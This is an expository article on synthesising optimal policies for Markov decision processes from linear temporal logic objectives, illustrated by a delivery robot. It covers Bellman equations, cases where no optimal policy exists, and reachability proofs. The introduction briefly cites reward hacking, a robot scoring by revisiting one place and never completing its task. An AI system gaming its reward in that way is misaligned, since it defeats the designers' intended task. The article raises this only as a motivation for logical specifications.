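# Policy synthesis for Markov decision processes under temporal logic objectives: what an optimal policy is and when one exists

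## What is being asked for when a policy is synthesised from a temporal formula?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system in which a controller picks actions and chance picks their outcomes. Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard studied MDPs in the 1950s for problems in operations research. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) lists later uses in robotics, stochastic planning, reinforcement learning and economics. Policy synthesis is the problem of computing a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that carries out a given task in a given MDP with the highest possible probability. The task is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "visit A and B, and keep coming home". Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer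 programs.

Much of the work on MDPs states the goal as a reward rather than a formula. The reward is a number that the controller receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Rewards are convenient to optimise but easy to get wrong. Suppose a robot should visit A and B once each, and its designer gives one point per visit to either place. A robot that visits A a hundred times and never visits B then scores higher than one that visits each once. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives this kind of mismatch, known as reward hacking, as a reason to state tasks in logic. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same argument using the task of patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles. Robotics uses MDPs because hardware is unreliable. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis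 for robot planning and control* (2026) lists disturbances, imprecise sensors and actuators, and modelling errors among the uncertainties an MDP can represent.

### States, actions and labels

An MDP has a finite set S of states, including an initial state s₀, and a finite set A of actions. For each action a available in state s, the transition function P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that a leads to state s′. Every state has at least one available action, so the process never stops. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

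Formulas refer to states through a finite set of basic facts called atomic propositions. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it.

As an example, suppose a robot starts at home, where it can wait, set out for A or set out for B. The trip to A succeeds with probability 0.9 and the trip to B with probability 0.8, and a failed trip breaks the robot permanently. From A or B it can only go home, and that trip always succeeds.

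| State | Label | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | home | wait | home |
| home | home | go to A | at A (0.9) or broken down (0.1) |
| home | home | go to B | at B (0.8) or broken down (0.2) |
| at A | a | return | home |
| at B | b | return | home |
| broken down | broken | stay | broken down |

A run is an infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁s₂… of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. A history is a finite prefix of a run, ending in a state. The labels of a run's states form an infinite word L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, in which each letter is a set of propositions. If the robot visits A once and then waits at home forever, the word is {home}{a}{home}{home}…. Runs are infinite even for tasks that finish, because a system with nothing left to do can repeat its last state.

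### What a policy may look at

A policy π maps every history to a probability distribution over the actions available in the history's last state. Baier and colleagues call it a scheduler, Kwiatkowska and Parker call it a strategy in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, and Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call it an adversary in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*.

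Policies differ in whether they use chance and in how much memory they use. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action after every history, while a randomised policy sometimes spreads its probability over several actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy also uses a bounded record of the past. It has a finite set M of memory states, an initial memory state m₀, an update function that computes the next memory state from the old one and the latest state and action, and an action function that maps a memory state and a current state to a distribution over actions. A memoryless policy is the special case in which M has one element.

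For the robot, "always go to A" is memoryless and deterministic. It is one of only three such policies, because home is the only state with a choice. "Toss a coin between waiting and going to A" is memoryless and randomised. "Alternate between A and B" needs one bit of memory. "Wait one step before the first trip, two before the second, three before the third" needs an unbounded counter, so no finite memory is enough. A policy can also use both memory and randomness. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that can attempt a job by a risky or a safe procedure, and a policy that picks the risky one with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and the safe one on every later attempt. Finite-memory policies matter because an engineer can install one directly, as a small automaton that reads the current state and returns the next action.

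All of these policies have access to the exact state, which is a strong assumption. Baier and colleagues illustrate it with the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant then keeps the first choice or switches. In their MDP, the state records whether the first pick was the door with the car, so a policy can keep when the pick was right, switch when it was wrong, and win with probability 1. A real contestant doesn't know whether the first pick was right, and wins with probability 2/3 by always switching or 1/3 by always keeping. A model in which the policy lacks this hidden information is a partially observable MDP.

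### How a policy gives probabilities to runs

Once a policy has settled the choices, only chance is left. Take a history h = s₀a₀s₁…sₜ and write hᵢ for the part of it that ends at sᵢ. The cylinder of h, Cyl(h), is the set of all runs that begin with h. Its probability under π is the product of the probabilities of every choice and every outcome along the way:

Pr(Cyl(h)) = π(h₀)(a₀) · P(s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(h₁)(a₁) · P(s₁, a₁, s₂) · … · π(hₜ₋₁)(aₜ₋₁) · P(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

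Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin each time it is at home to choose between waiting and going to A. The probability that it waits once and then reaches A is 0.5 · 1 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.225.

Most tasks correspond to more complicated sets of runs than a single cylinder. "The robot reaches B at some point" is a union of countably many cylinders, one for each history that ends with a first arrival at B. "The robot reaches B infinitely often" is a countable intersection of such unions, because it requires a visit after step n for every n. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, the cylinder probabilities extend to all sets built from cylinders by complements and countable unions. The extension is unique because any two cylinders are either disjoint or nested, so each policy fixes exactly one probability measure on runs. Etessami notes in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory* that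 the set of runs satisfying an LTL formula has a probability under this measure, whatever the policy.

Under this measure, "with probability 1" is weaker than "on every run". Baier and colleagues give the example of a protocol that resends a message until it gets through, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The message arrives within three attempts with probability 0.999, and it arrives eventually with probability 1. There is still a run on which every attempt fails, but it has probability 0 and so does not affect policy synthesis.

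### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas start from atomic propositions and combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until". Whether a formula holds depends on a word σ₀σ₁σ₂… and a position i in it:

- a proposition p holds at i if p belongs to σᵢ;
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both φ and ψ do;
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1;
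- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i to j − 1.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0, and a run satisfies it if the run's word does. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way.

Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. F φ stands for true U φ and means that φ holds now or at some later time ("eventually"). G φ stands for ¬F¬φ and means that φ holds now and forever ("always"). Nesting them gives the two standard statements about the long run. GF p means that at every moment p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. FG p means that from some moment on p always holds. FG p implies GF p, but GF p does not imply FG p. For example, a robot that shuttles between home and A forever satisfies GF home but violates FG home.

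Recent robotics papers use formulas of this size. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) gives an agent in an office the task F A ∧ G¬B, to reach A and never touch B, and the task FG C, to reach C and remain there. Another of its tasks, of the form G(g₂ → F g₁) ∧ G¬trap, is to avoid traps and, after every visit to the second goal, eventually visit the first. The robot in *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (2026) has to keep gathering data, recharging and uploading forever, which is written GF gather ∧ GF recharge ∧ GF upload. Deadlines can also be expressed, as long as they are measured in steps. For example, "b within two steps" is b ∨ X b ∨ XX b. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that an until-operator with a step bound shortens formulas but adds no expressive power.

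LTL cannot rank the runs that satisfy a formula. The gather–recharge–upload paper compares two patrol cycles that both satisfy the task and spend the same share of time in every location, but one does the jobs in a better order. The two are equally good under the formula alone, so the paper adds a separate requirement on how often particular sequences occur. Discounted LTL, the subject of Alur and colleagues' paper, addresses the problem differently by making satisfaction a number between 0 and 1 and giving later events less weight.

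### Automata and ω-regular objectives

Every LTL formula defines a set of infinite words, and finite automata can also describe such sets. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and transitions that it follows as it reads a word letter by letter. A state may have several transitions for the same letter. The automaton accepts an infinite word if at least one way of reading the word passes through accepting states infinitely often. An ω-regular objective is a set of infinite words that some Büchi automaton accepts. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular objective, though the automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula. Some ω-regular objectives cannot be expressed in LTL, such as "a holds at every even position, whatever happens at the odd ones".

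A deterministic automaton has exactly one transition for each state and letter. Determinism does not reduce expressive power for automata on finite words, but it does for Büchi automata. The standard counterexample is FG¬b ("only finitely many b's"). If a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly those words, it would eventually reach an accepting state when reading letters without b, because a word with finitely many b's belongs to the set. For the same reason, it would reach an accepting state again after reading one b and then enough letters without b. Repeating this forever produces a word with infinitely many b's that the automaton accepts, which is a contradiction. Deterministic automata with richer acceptance conditions, such as Rabin automata, can express every ω-regular objective. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs of state sets, and the automaton accepts if, for at least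 one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Determinism matters for MDPs because the correct transition in a nondeterministic automaton may depend on later letters, and in an MDP those depend on random outcomes that have not happened yet.

### The problem, and three tasks for the robot

Alur and colleagues define the synthesis problem as computing an optimal policy, when one exists, given an MDP, a labelling function and a formula. For ordinary LTL, optimal means roughly that no other policy satisfies the formula with higher probability. Kwiatkowska and Parker also state a version with a threshold, where the goal is any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a given probability p. They add that in practice one often computes the highest achievable probability instead, along with a policy that achieves it. In both versions the answer is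 a policy for the whole MDP that specifies what to do after every history. A fixed list of moves would not be enough, since the controller does not know in advance which ones will fail.

Three tasks for the robot, each stricter than the one before, are enough to bring out most of the theory:

1. F b: visit B at some point.
2. F a ∧ F b: visit A at some point and B at some point.
3. F a ∧ F b ∧ GF home: visit both, and be at home infinitely often.

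The second formula does not specify the order of A and B. "First A, then B" would be F(a ∧ F b). The similar-looking F(a ∧ b) cannot be satisfied, because it requires a and b to hold at the same moment and no state has both labels.

In the third formula, GF home lets the robot keep travelling forever, provided that it keeps coming back home. G home would require it to be at home always, and FG home would require it to stay there from some point on. In this model the robot can fail to come back only by breaking down, so GF home holds on exactly those runs where it never breaks down. Suppose it visits A, returns, visits B, returns, sets out for A again and breaks down on the way. That run satisfies the first two formulas, since nothing later can undo a visit, but it violates the third.

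## What does it mean for a policy to be optimal?

No policy can guarantee that the robot visits both places, since any trip may break it. A policy only fixes how likely each outcome is, so a comparison between policies has to average over runs. Write ⟦φ, ρ⟧ for the degree to which a run ρ satisfies a formula φ, a number from 0 to 1. Alur and colleagues define the value of a policy π as the expectation of that number over the runs that π produces:

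J(π, φ) = E_π ⟦φ, ρ⟧

In ordinary LTL, a run satisfies φ to degree 1 if φ holds on it and 0 if it does not, so the expected degree is the probability that φ holds. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, also use expected values, but they let an objective be any bounded measurable function on runs. An event is the special case where the function takes only the values 0 and 1. When intermediate degrees are possible, very different policies can have the same value. For example, a policy that achieves degree 0.5 on every run has the same value as one that achieves 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise.

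Here are the values of six policies for the robot under its three tasks, starting from home:

| Policy | F b | F a ∧ F b | F a ∧ F b ∧ GF home |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go to B, then wait at home | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| go to A, then to B, then wait at home | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| go to B, then to A, then wait at home | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| go to B and A in turn forever | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
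| toss a fair coin between A and B before every trip, forever | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0 |

The robot in the fifth row does exactly what the one above it does until both visits are over, but it never stops travelling, so its row ends in zero. It survives each round of two trips with probability 0.72, and n rounds with probability 0.72ⁿ. This tends to 0 as n grows, so the robot breaks down with probability 1.

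We can prove by induction on φ that the set of runs satisfying φ is always measurable, that is, has a probability. Let R(φ, i) be the set of runs on which φ holds at position i.

- For a proposition p, membership in R(p, i) depends only on the first i + 1 states, so R(p, i) is a finite union of cylinders.
- R(¬φ, i) is the complement of R(φ, i), and R(φ ∧ ψ, i) is the intersection of R(φ, i) and R(ψ, i).
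- R(X φ, i) is R(φ, i + 1).
- R(φ U ψ, i) is the union, over all j ≥ i, of R(ψ, j) ∩ R(φ, i) ∩ … ∩ R(φ, j − 1).

Every step uses only complements, countable unions and countable intersections, and the probability measure is defined on every set built this way. For an ω-regular objective that LTL cannot express, we can use a deterministic Rabin automaton instead. A Rabin condition combines finitely many statements of the form "the automaton visits q infinitely often", which are measurable for the same reason as "the robot reaches B infinitely often".

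### The optimal value

The optimal value of φ is the supremum of the values of all policies, including those with unlimited memory and those that randomise:

J*(φ) = sup_π J(π, φ)

The supremum J*(φ) is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. It always exists, because every value lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if J(π, φ) = J*(φ), and ε-optimal if J(π, φ) ≥ J*(φ) − ε. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) also uses these two definitions outside temporal logic, for a controller that maximises the expected utility of a numerical payoff.

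For the robot's second task, F a ∧ F b, the optimal value is 0.72. To visit both places, the robot must survive its first trip to A and its first trip to B, and no policy can make both trips succeed with probability above 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72. The policies in the table that reach this bound are therefore optimal.

For every ε > 0 there is an ε-optimal policy. If every policy fell short of J* by more than ε, then J* − ε would be an upper bound, and J* would not be the smallest one. The argument does not work for ε = 0, and in some cases no optimal policy exists.

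### A best value that no policy reaches

Consider a deterministic model with two states, "in" and "out". From "in", the controller can stay or leave, and once it is in "out" it cannot return. A run that stays for k steps and then leaves earns 1 − 1/(k + 1). A run that never leaves earns 0.

Leaving at the first opportunity (k = 1) earns 0.5. Leaving after 9 steps earns 0.9, and after 99 steps 0.99. The optimal value is therefore 1, since runs can earn arbitrarily close to 1 but never more. No run earns exactly 1, because waiting one more step before leaving always earns more, and never leaving earns nothing.

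Randomising does not help. As long as the controller is in the first state, there is only one possible history of each length, so any policy, with whatever memory, comes down to a list of weights: qₖ is the probability of leaving after exactly k steps, and q∞ the probability of never leaving. The amount by which the policy falls short of 1 is

1 − J(π) = q∞ + q₁/2 + q₂/3 + q₃/4 + …

The weights sum to 1, so at least one is positive, and so is the shortfall.

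A fairly natural formula produces this payoff. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) keep the ordinary operators and add discounted ones, in which an event at position i counts with weight η(i). One of their stock examples is η(i) = 1/(i + 1). If p is true only in the first state, the formula F ¬p ∧ G_η p means "leave eventually, and keep p true for as long as possible". The undiscounted part, F ¬p, is worth 1 if the run leaves and 0 if it never does. The discounted part, G_η p, is worth 1 − η(k) if p first fails at position k. A conjunction is worth the smaller of its two parts, which gives the payoffs above. The problem arises because F ¬p does not penalize delay. In Alur and colleagues' logic every operator discounts, so a very late departure would be worth almost nothing and some finite wait would be best.

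So a finite or deterministic model does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists, and one has to prove existence separately for each class of objectives. Optimal policies do exist for ordinary LTL objectives on finite MDPs. With infinitely many states, they may not exist even for reaching a target, as Mayr and Munday point out.

Papers sometimes assume conditions that guarantee an optimal policy exists. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) studies deterministic systems and grades each run by a robustness score, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. The paper assumes that the scores of atomic propositions take finitely many values, so that maxima exist, and notes that without this assumption its method yields only ε-optimal policies. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch,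 Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies economics-style models in which a controller weighs the stages of an endless process by a finitely additive measure, roughly a generalised long-run average. Neyman had shown that optimal policies exist in finite MDPs if the measure meets an extra condition about the time value of money. Flesch and colleagues drop this condition and construct a case with no optimal policy, randomised or not.

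### Optimal from where?

The definition of J fixes an initial state, and a policy that is optimal from one state can be suboptimal from another. For the robot's second task, the policy "make one trip to A, then one to B, then wait" is optimal from home, with value 0.72. If the robot starts at A, the first half of the task is already complete, so returning home and then heading for B succeeds with probability 0.8. The policy still has the robot make an unnecessary trip to A before going to B, so its value is again 0.72.

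Mayr and Munday call a memoryless policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal from every state. They also warn that the terminology is inconsistent, since some authors call a memoryless policy "stationary ε-optimal" if it is ε-optimal from every state and "semi-stationary" if it is ε-optimal only from a fixed start state.

A stricter requirement is that the policy be optimal after every history. A policy π that is optimal from the initial state is also optimal after any history h that it produces with positive probability, because otherwise switching to a better continuation after h would raise the value by Pr(h) times the improvement. But π can be suboptimal after histories that it produces with probability 0. For the task F b, the policy "set out for B at once, but if you are later at home without having tried, wait forever" has the optimal value, 0.8. If an operator holds the robot back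 for one step, it will then wait forever, with value 0, although 0.8 was still achievable.

So and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is optimal after every history, because they want to build a safety filter, a program that lets another controller act and overrides it only when the specification is at risk of being violated. The history before an override comes from that other controller, which may have made all sorts of bad choices.

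### Optimal among which policies?

An "optimal memoryless policy" or "optimal finite-memory policy" attains the supremum over a smaller class of policies, which can be much lower than the supremum over all policies. Among deterministic memoryless policies, the best value for F a ∧ F b is 0, because such a policy makes the same choice every time it is at home and so never visits both places. A memoryless policy that randomises can achieve about 0.63 by picking A on roughly 56% of its trips. A policy that remembers whether it has made its first trip achieves 0.72. For the third task, which adds GF home, every memoryless policy has value 0, because a memoryless policy that can visit both places must keep setting out with the same probabilities forever, and a breakdown eventually occurs.

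The gap can be as wide as possible. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, give an MDP with one state and two actions, labelled 0 and 1. The task is to choose an infinite sequence of digits d₀d₁d₂… such that

d₀ + (2/3)d₁ + (2/3)²d₂ + … = 3/2 exactly.

Some sequence has this sum, and a policy with infinite memory can follow it step by step and achieve a value of 1. However, no eventually periodic sequence has this sum, and a deterministic finite-memory policy in this MDP can only generate eventually periodic sequences. Bertrand and colleagues prove that randomised finite-memory policies also hit the target with probability 0. Every finite-memory policy is therefore optimal among finite-memory policies.

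Bertrand and colleagues use separate terms for policies that are optimal among all policies and those that are optimal among finite-memory policies. They can compute the finite-memory optimum for all tasks of this kind, but computing the optimum over all policies was still an open problem when they published in September 2026. Their task is not ω-regular. For ω-regular objectives on finite MDPs, the best finite-memory policy does as well as any policy.

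### Almost-sure and limit-sure

When the optimal value J*(φ) is 1, an optimal policy exists exactly when a controller can satisfy φ almost surely, meaning that some policy satisfies φ with probability 1. A controller can satisfy φ limit-surely if J*(φ) = 1, that is, if for every ε > 0 some policy satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − ε. Almost-sure satisfaction implies limit-sure satisfaction, but the converse can fail. In the typical case, which Etessami describes, there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … where πᵢ succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁱ, but no policy succeeds with probability 1. He traces the term "limit-sure" to work on concurrent reachability games, in which a controller faces an opponent. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) defines the two notions separately for a controller that faces several possible MDPs.

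On a single finite MDP with a single ordinary objective, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states this for reaching a target. It adds that for staying inside a safe set, both also coincide with sure satisfaction, where the objective holds on every run the policy can produce. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, state that almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide for parity objectives, which can express every ω-regular objective.

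They also give an example in which adding one hard rule leaves no optimal policy. The controller can try or give up. A try succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads back to the same choice, and both success and giving up are final. The goal is to maximize the probability of success, subject to the rule that every run must eventually end in success or giving up. Without the rule, the controller could try forever and succeed with probability 1. But that policy allows a run on which every try fails, which breaks the rule even though it has probability 0. So the controller has to give up after some number N of failures, and its chance of success is at most 1 − 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.999 for ten tries. The supremum is 1, but no policy that obeys the rule reaches it.

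### Maximising or meeting a threshold

The threshold problem is to find a policy that satisfies φ with probability at least p. Because J*(φ) is a supremum, such a policy exists if p < J*(φ) and does not exist if p > J*(φ). If p = J*(φ), one exists only if there is an optimal policy. Almost-sure satisfaction is the threshold problem with p = 1, while limit-sure satisfaction requires only that J*(φ) = 1.

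A simpler policy can be enough when the objective only has to be met with a threshold probability. If the robot must satisfy F a ∧ F b with probability at least 0.6, the coin-tossing policy in the table suffices, and it needs no memory. Its probability of success is nearly 0.1 below the maximum.

Thresholds can also make a problem computationally simpler. Etessami notes that in some kinds of model the optimal value is irrational even though every probability in the description is rational, so an algorithm that could not write the value down might still compare it with a rational threshold or approximate it to within ε. Almagor and colleagues work with models without probabilities and with a formula that can take infinitely many values. Once they fix a threshold, they only need to know which side of it a run's value falls on, and they can translate the question into an ordinary Büchi automaton.

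### Why optimal policies are rarely unique

The task F b has infinitely many optimal policies, since "wait n steps, then go to B" is optimal for every n. The robot may also do anything after it visits B, because no later event can undo F b. Likewise, it may do anything after a history that the policy produces with probability 0.

*Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Ding, Smith and colleagues, makes the same observation about LTL in general. Many policies typically maximise the probability of satisfying a formula. They behave alike on the way to a certain set of accepting states, where they can ensure that the formula is satisfied. Since these policies are all equally likely to satisfy the formula, Ding and colleagues choose one with the lowest average cost between repeated visits to some place, such as a station where a robot uploads data.

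It also gives no reason to hurry. In a two-state example from So and colleagues, the action names the next state, 0 or 1, and the task is to reach state 1 eventually. State 1 is always one step away, so whichever action the controller takes now, the best it can still achieve is 1, and both actions look equally good at every step. A policy that always picks an action of maximal value may therefore pick 0 every time and never reach state 1. The robot has the same problem when it waits at home. Each wait leaves the optimal value at 0.8, but waiting forever is worth 0. Knowing the optimal value at every state is therefore not enough to act optimally. To fix this, So and colleagues find the shortest time in which the best score is achievable and choose actions that meet that deadline.

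The value also doesn't depend on what the agent does once the formula can no longer be satisfied. For example, the office agent's task is F A ∧ G ¬B, to reach A and never touch B. If it touches B once, the formula is false on every continuation, so every policy has value 0 from then on. Touching B again or giving up on A doesn't change that value. The stricter definition, optimality after every history, doesn't rule out such behavior, because every policy attains the best available value when that value is 0. A designer who cares how the agent behaves after a failure has to specify that in the formula, or use a logic with degrees of satisfaction in which some failures are worse than others.

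## Why is there always a simple best policy for reaching a target?

The robot's first task, F b, is to reach a certain state at some point. An objective of this form, F target, is a reachability objective, and T will stand for the set of states labeled "target". Reachability matters beyond such simple tasks because synthesis for any LTL formula on a finite MDP reduces to reachability in a larger MDP. For any reachability objective, there is a single memoryless deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

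Until the robot reaches B, its prospects depend only on where it is now, and afterwards nothing it does matters, so it has nothing to remember. Randomising should not help either, because the value of a mix of actions is a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the highest of them. But this doesn't prove that a best policy exists, and the recipe it suggests, picking a best action in every state, can produce a policy that is far from optimal.

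### The Bellman equations

Let V(s) be the optimal value of F target when the process starts in state s, that is, the supremum over all policies of the probability of reaching T from s. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equations:

V(s) = 1 if s is in T

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) if s is not in T

The sum is over the next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. Outside T, the controller has to take at least one step, and if that step leads to s′, the best it can achieve from there is V(s′).

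Take the system from Forejt and colleagues that can attempt a job by a risky or a safe procedure. In one version of Forejt and colleagues' example, a risky attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. A safe attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise puts the system back at the start. If x is the value at the start, then

x = max{0.5, 0.3 + 0.6x}

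The only solution is x = 0.75. A single risky attempt is more likely to succeed than a single safe one, but the safe procedure usually allows another try. The equation accounts for this because x appears on both sides.

For the robot and F b, writing x(A) and x(B) for the values at A and at B, the equations are:

- x(home) = max{x(home), 0.9 · x(A) + 0.1 · x(broken), 0.8 · x(B) + 0.2 · x(broken)}
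- x(A) = x(home)
- x(B) = 1
- x(broken) = x(broken)

The last equation holds for any number, although a broken robot has value 0. If we set x(broken) = 0, the first equation becomes x(home) = max{x(home), 0.9 · x(home), 0.8}, which every number from 0.8 to 1 still solves. This happens because the action "wait" contributes the term x(home) to the maximum. So V is only one of many solutions to the Bellman equations.

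Baier and colleagues state without proof that the solution is unique once every state that cannot reach T has the value 0. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) repeats the statement. The robot example contradicts it, since the robot can reach B from home. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives another counterexample with three states, where every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the equation at the first state.

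### The least solution

V is the least non-negative solution of the equations, meaning that V(s) ≤ x(s) in every state s for every other non-negative solution x. Much of the literature, including *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), calls V the smallest fixed point, because putting a solution into the right-hand side of the equations gives the same solution back.

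Etessami derives this by induction on the number of steps. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching T from s within k steps. Then V₀ is 1 in T and 0 elsewhere, and substituting Vₖ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations gives Vₖ₊₁.

Now let x be any non-negative solution. Then V₀ ≤ x in every state, because x is 1 in T and at least 0 elsewhere. Suppose Vₖ ≤ x. Increasing the values in the right-hand side never decreases the result. Since substituting Vₖ gives Vₖ₊₁ and substituting x gives x, it follows that Vₖ₊₁ ≤ x. By induction, Vₖ ≤ x for every k.

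The bound x(s) on Vₖ(s) also holds for V(s). For any policy, the probability of ever reaching T from s is the limit of the probabilities of reaching it within k steps, and each of those is at most Vₖ(s). Hence V(s) is at most the limit of the Vₖ(s), which is at most x(s).

For the robot, V₁(home) is already 0.8, and allowing more steps does not raise it. At A the robot needs two steps, so V₁(A) = 0 and V₂(A) = 0.8. The values of F b are therefore 0.8 at home, 0.8 at A, 1 at B and 0 after a breakdown. Computing V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on in turn is called value iteration.

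The theorem is old, but Chatterjee and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to prove in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs line by line. The computer proof relies on the right-hand side being continuous, so that the limit can be taken inside it, and they could not find a fully formal proof in the literature.

### A linear program

The induction never used the full strength of "x is a solution". It works just as well if x(s) is at least as large as the right-hand side. Any such x is an upper bound on V, and V is itself one of them, so V is the smallest in every state at once. That makes it the unique solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all linear:

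minimise Σ x(s) over all states s, subject to

- x(s) = 1 for every s in T;
- x(s) ≥ 0 for every s not in T;
- x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every s not in T and every action a available in s.

The linear program replaces the maximum with one constraint per action. For the robot, "wait" gives x(home) ≥ x(home), which is always true and can be dropped. The trip to B gives x(home) ≥ 0.8 + 0.2 · x(broken). Minimising then gives x(broken) = 0 and x(home) = x(A) = 0.8. Standard algorithms solve linear programs exactly in polynomial time, and if the transition probabilities are rational, so are the optimal values.

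Numbers that satisfy the constraints can be useful even if they aren't optimal. For example, the values 0.85 at home and at A, 1 at B and 0 at "broken down" satisfy all the constraints, so no policy gets the robot from home to B with probability above 0.85. Chatterjee and colleagues use such numbers as certificates, which anyone can check with a few multiplications, without trusting the software that produced them.

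### Why a best action may lead nowhere

Suppose now that V is known exactly and the robot needs a policy. The obvious recipe is to choose, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. At home the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | Expected value of V after it |
|---|---|
| wait | 0.8 |
| go to A | 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 |
| go to B | 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8 |

Waiting ties with going to B, so the recipe also allows the policy that waits forever and scores 0.

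Suppose a memoryless policy π follows the recipe and picks a maximising action in every state. The probabilities with which π reaches T are the least solution of the Bellman equations with π's action in place of the maximum. V also solves these equations, because π's actions attain the maximum, but it need not be the least solution. So we can conclude only that π's probabilities are at most V, which was already clear. For the policy that waits, the equation at home is x(home) = x(home), whose least solution is 0.

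The repaired policy chooses, among the maximising actions, one that makes progress towards T. Let d(s) be the length of the shortest path from s to T that uses only maximising actions and has positive probability, with d(s) = ∞ if there is no such path. For the robot, d is 0 at B, 1 at home, 2 at A and ∞ after a breakdown. In every state where d(s) is positive and finite, the repaired policy takes a maximising action that can lead to a state at distance d(s) − 1. At home, the only such action is the trip to B. In all other states, the policy may take any action.

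Forejt and colleagues get the same effect without computing distances. As the values Vₖ increase, their algorithm records an action for each state and replaces it only when another action is strictly better. It records the trip to B when that trip raises the value from 0 to 0.8. Waiting at home never improves on the current value, so it never replaces the trip.

### Proof that the repaired policy is optimal

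The repaired policy π is memoryless and deterministic, and it does not depend on where the process starts. The proof that π attains V(s) from every state s has three steps.

**From every state with positive value, T is at finite distance.** Suppose some states have positive value but infinite distance. Let m be the highest value among them, and let M be the set of those with value m. A maximising action in M cannot lead to a state at finite distance, because the state it started from would then be at finite distance too. So all its possible next states have value at most m. Their average is m, so each has value exactly m and lies in M. Maximising actions therefore never leave M, and M contains no target, so a policy can reach T from M only by taking some other action in M. There are finitely many of those, each with value less than m, so each has value at most m − δ for some fixed δ > 0.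 Hence no policy reaches T from M with probability above m − δ, or above 0 if every action in M is maximising. This contradicts the definition of m as the supremum of these probabilities over all policies.

With probability 1, a run under π reaches either T or a state of value 0. To see why, let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP and n the number of states. From any state of positive value outside T, each step of π brings the process closer to T with probability at least p, so the process reaches T within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. A run that stays among such states gets this chance every n steps, and the probability of missing it every time is 0. A state of value 0 leads only to states of value 0, since any action that could lead to a state of positive value would make its own value positive.

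**The probability of reaching T is V(s).** We stop each run when it reaches T. Since π takes only maximising actions wherever the value is positive, the expected value of V stays the same after each step, so it is still V(s) after k steps, for every k. By the second step of the proof, the probability that a run has reached either T, where V is 1, or a state where V is 0 tends to 1 as k grows. The expected value of V therefore tends to the probability of reaching T, so that probability is V(s).

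The supremum over all policies, including those that use memory and randomness, is therefore a maximum over the memoryless deterministic ones, of which there are finitely many. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the same finiteness to replace suprema by maxima. The robot has three such policies. Starting from home, they satisfy F b with probability 0 (wait), 0 (go to A) and 0.8 (go to B).

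The proof also relies heavily on the MDP having finitely many states. With infinitely many, there may be no highest value m and no fixed δ, and pⁿ is undefined. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) says that much of the usual theory, including its methods of proof, fails for MDPs with infinitely many states.

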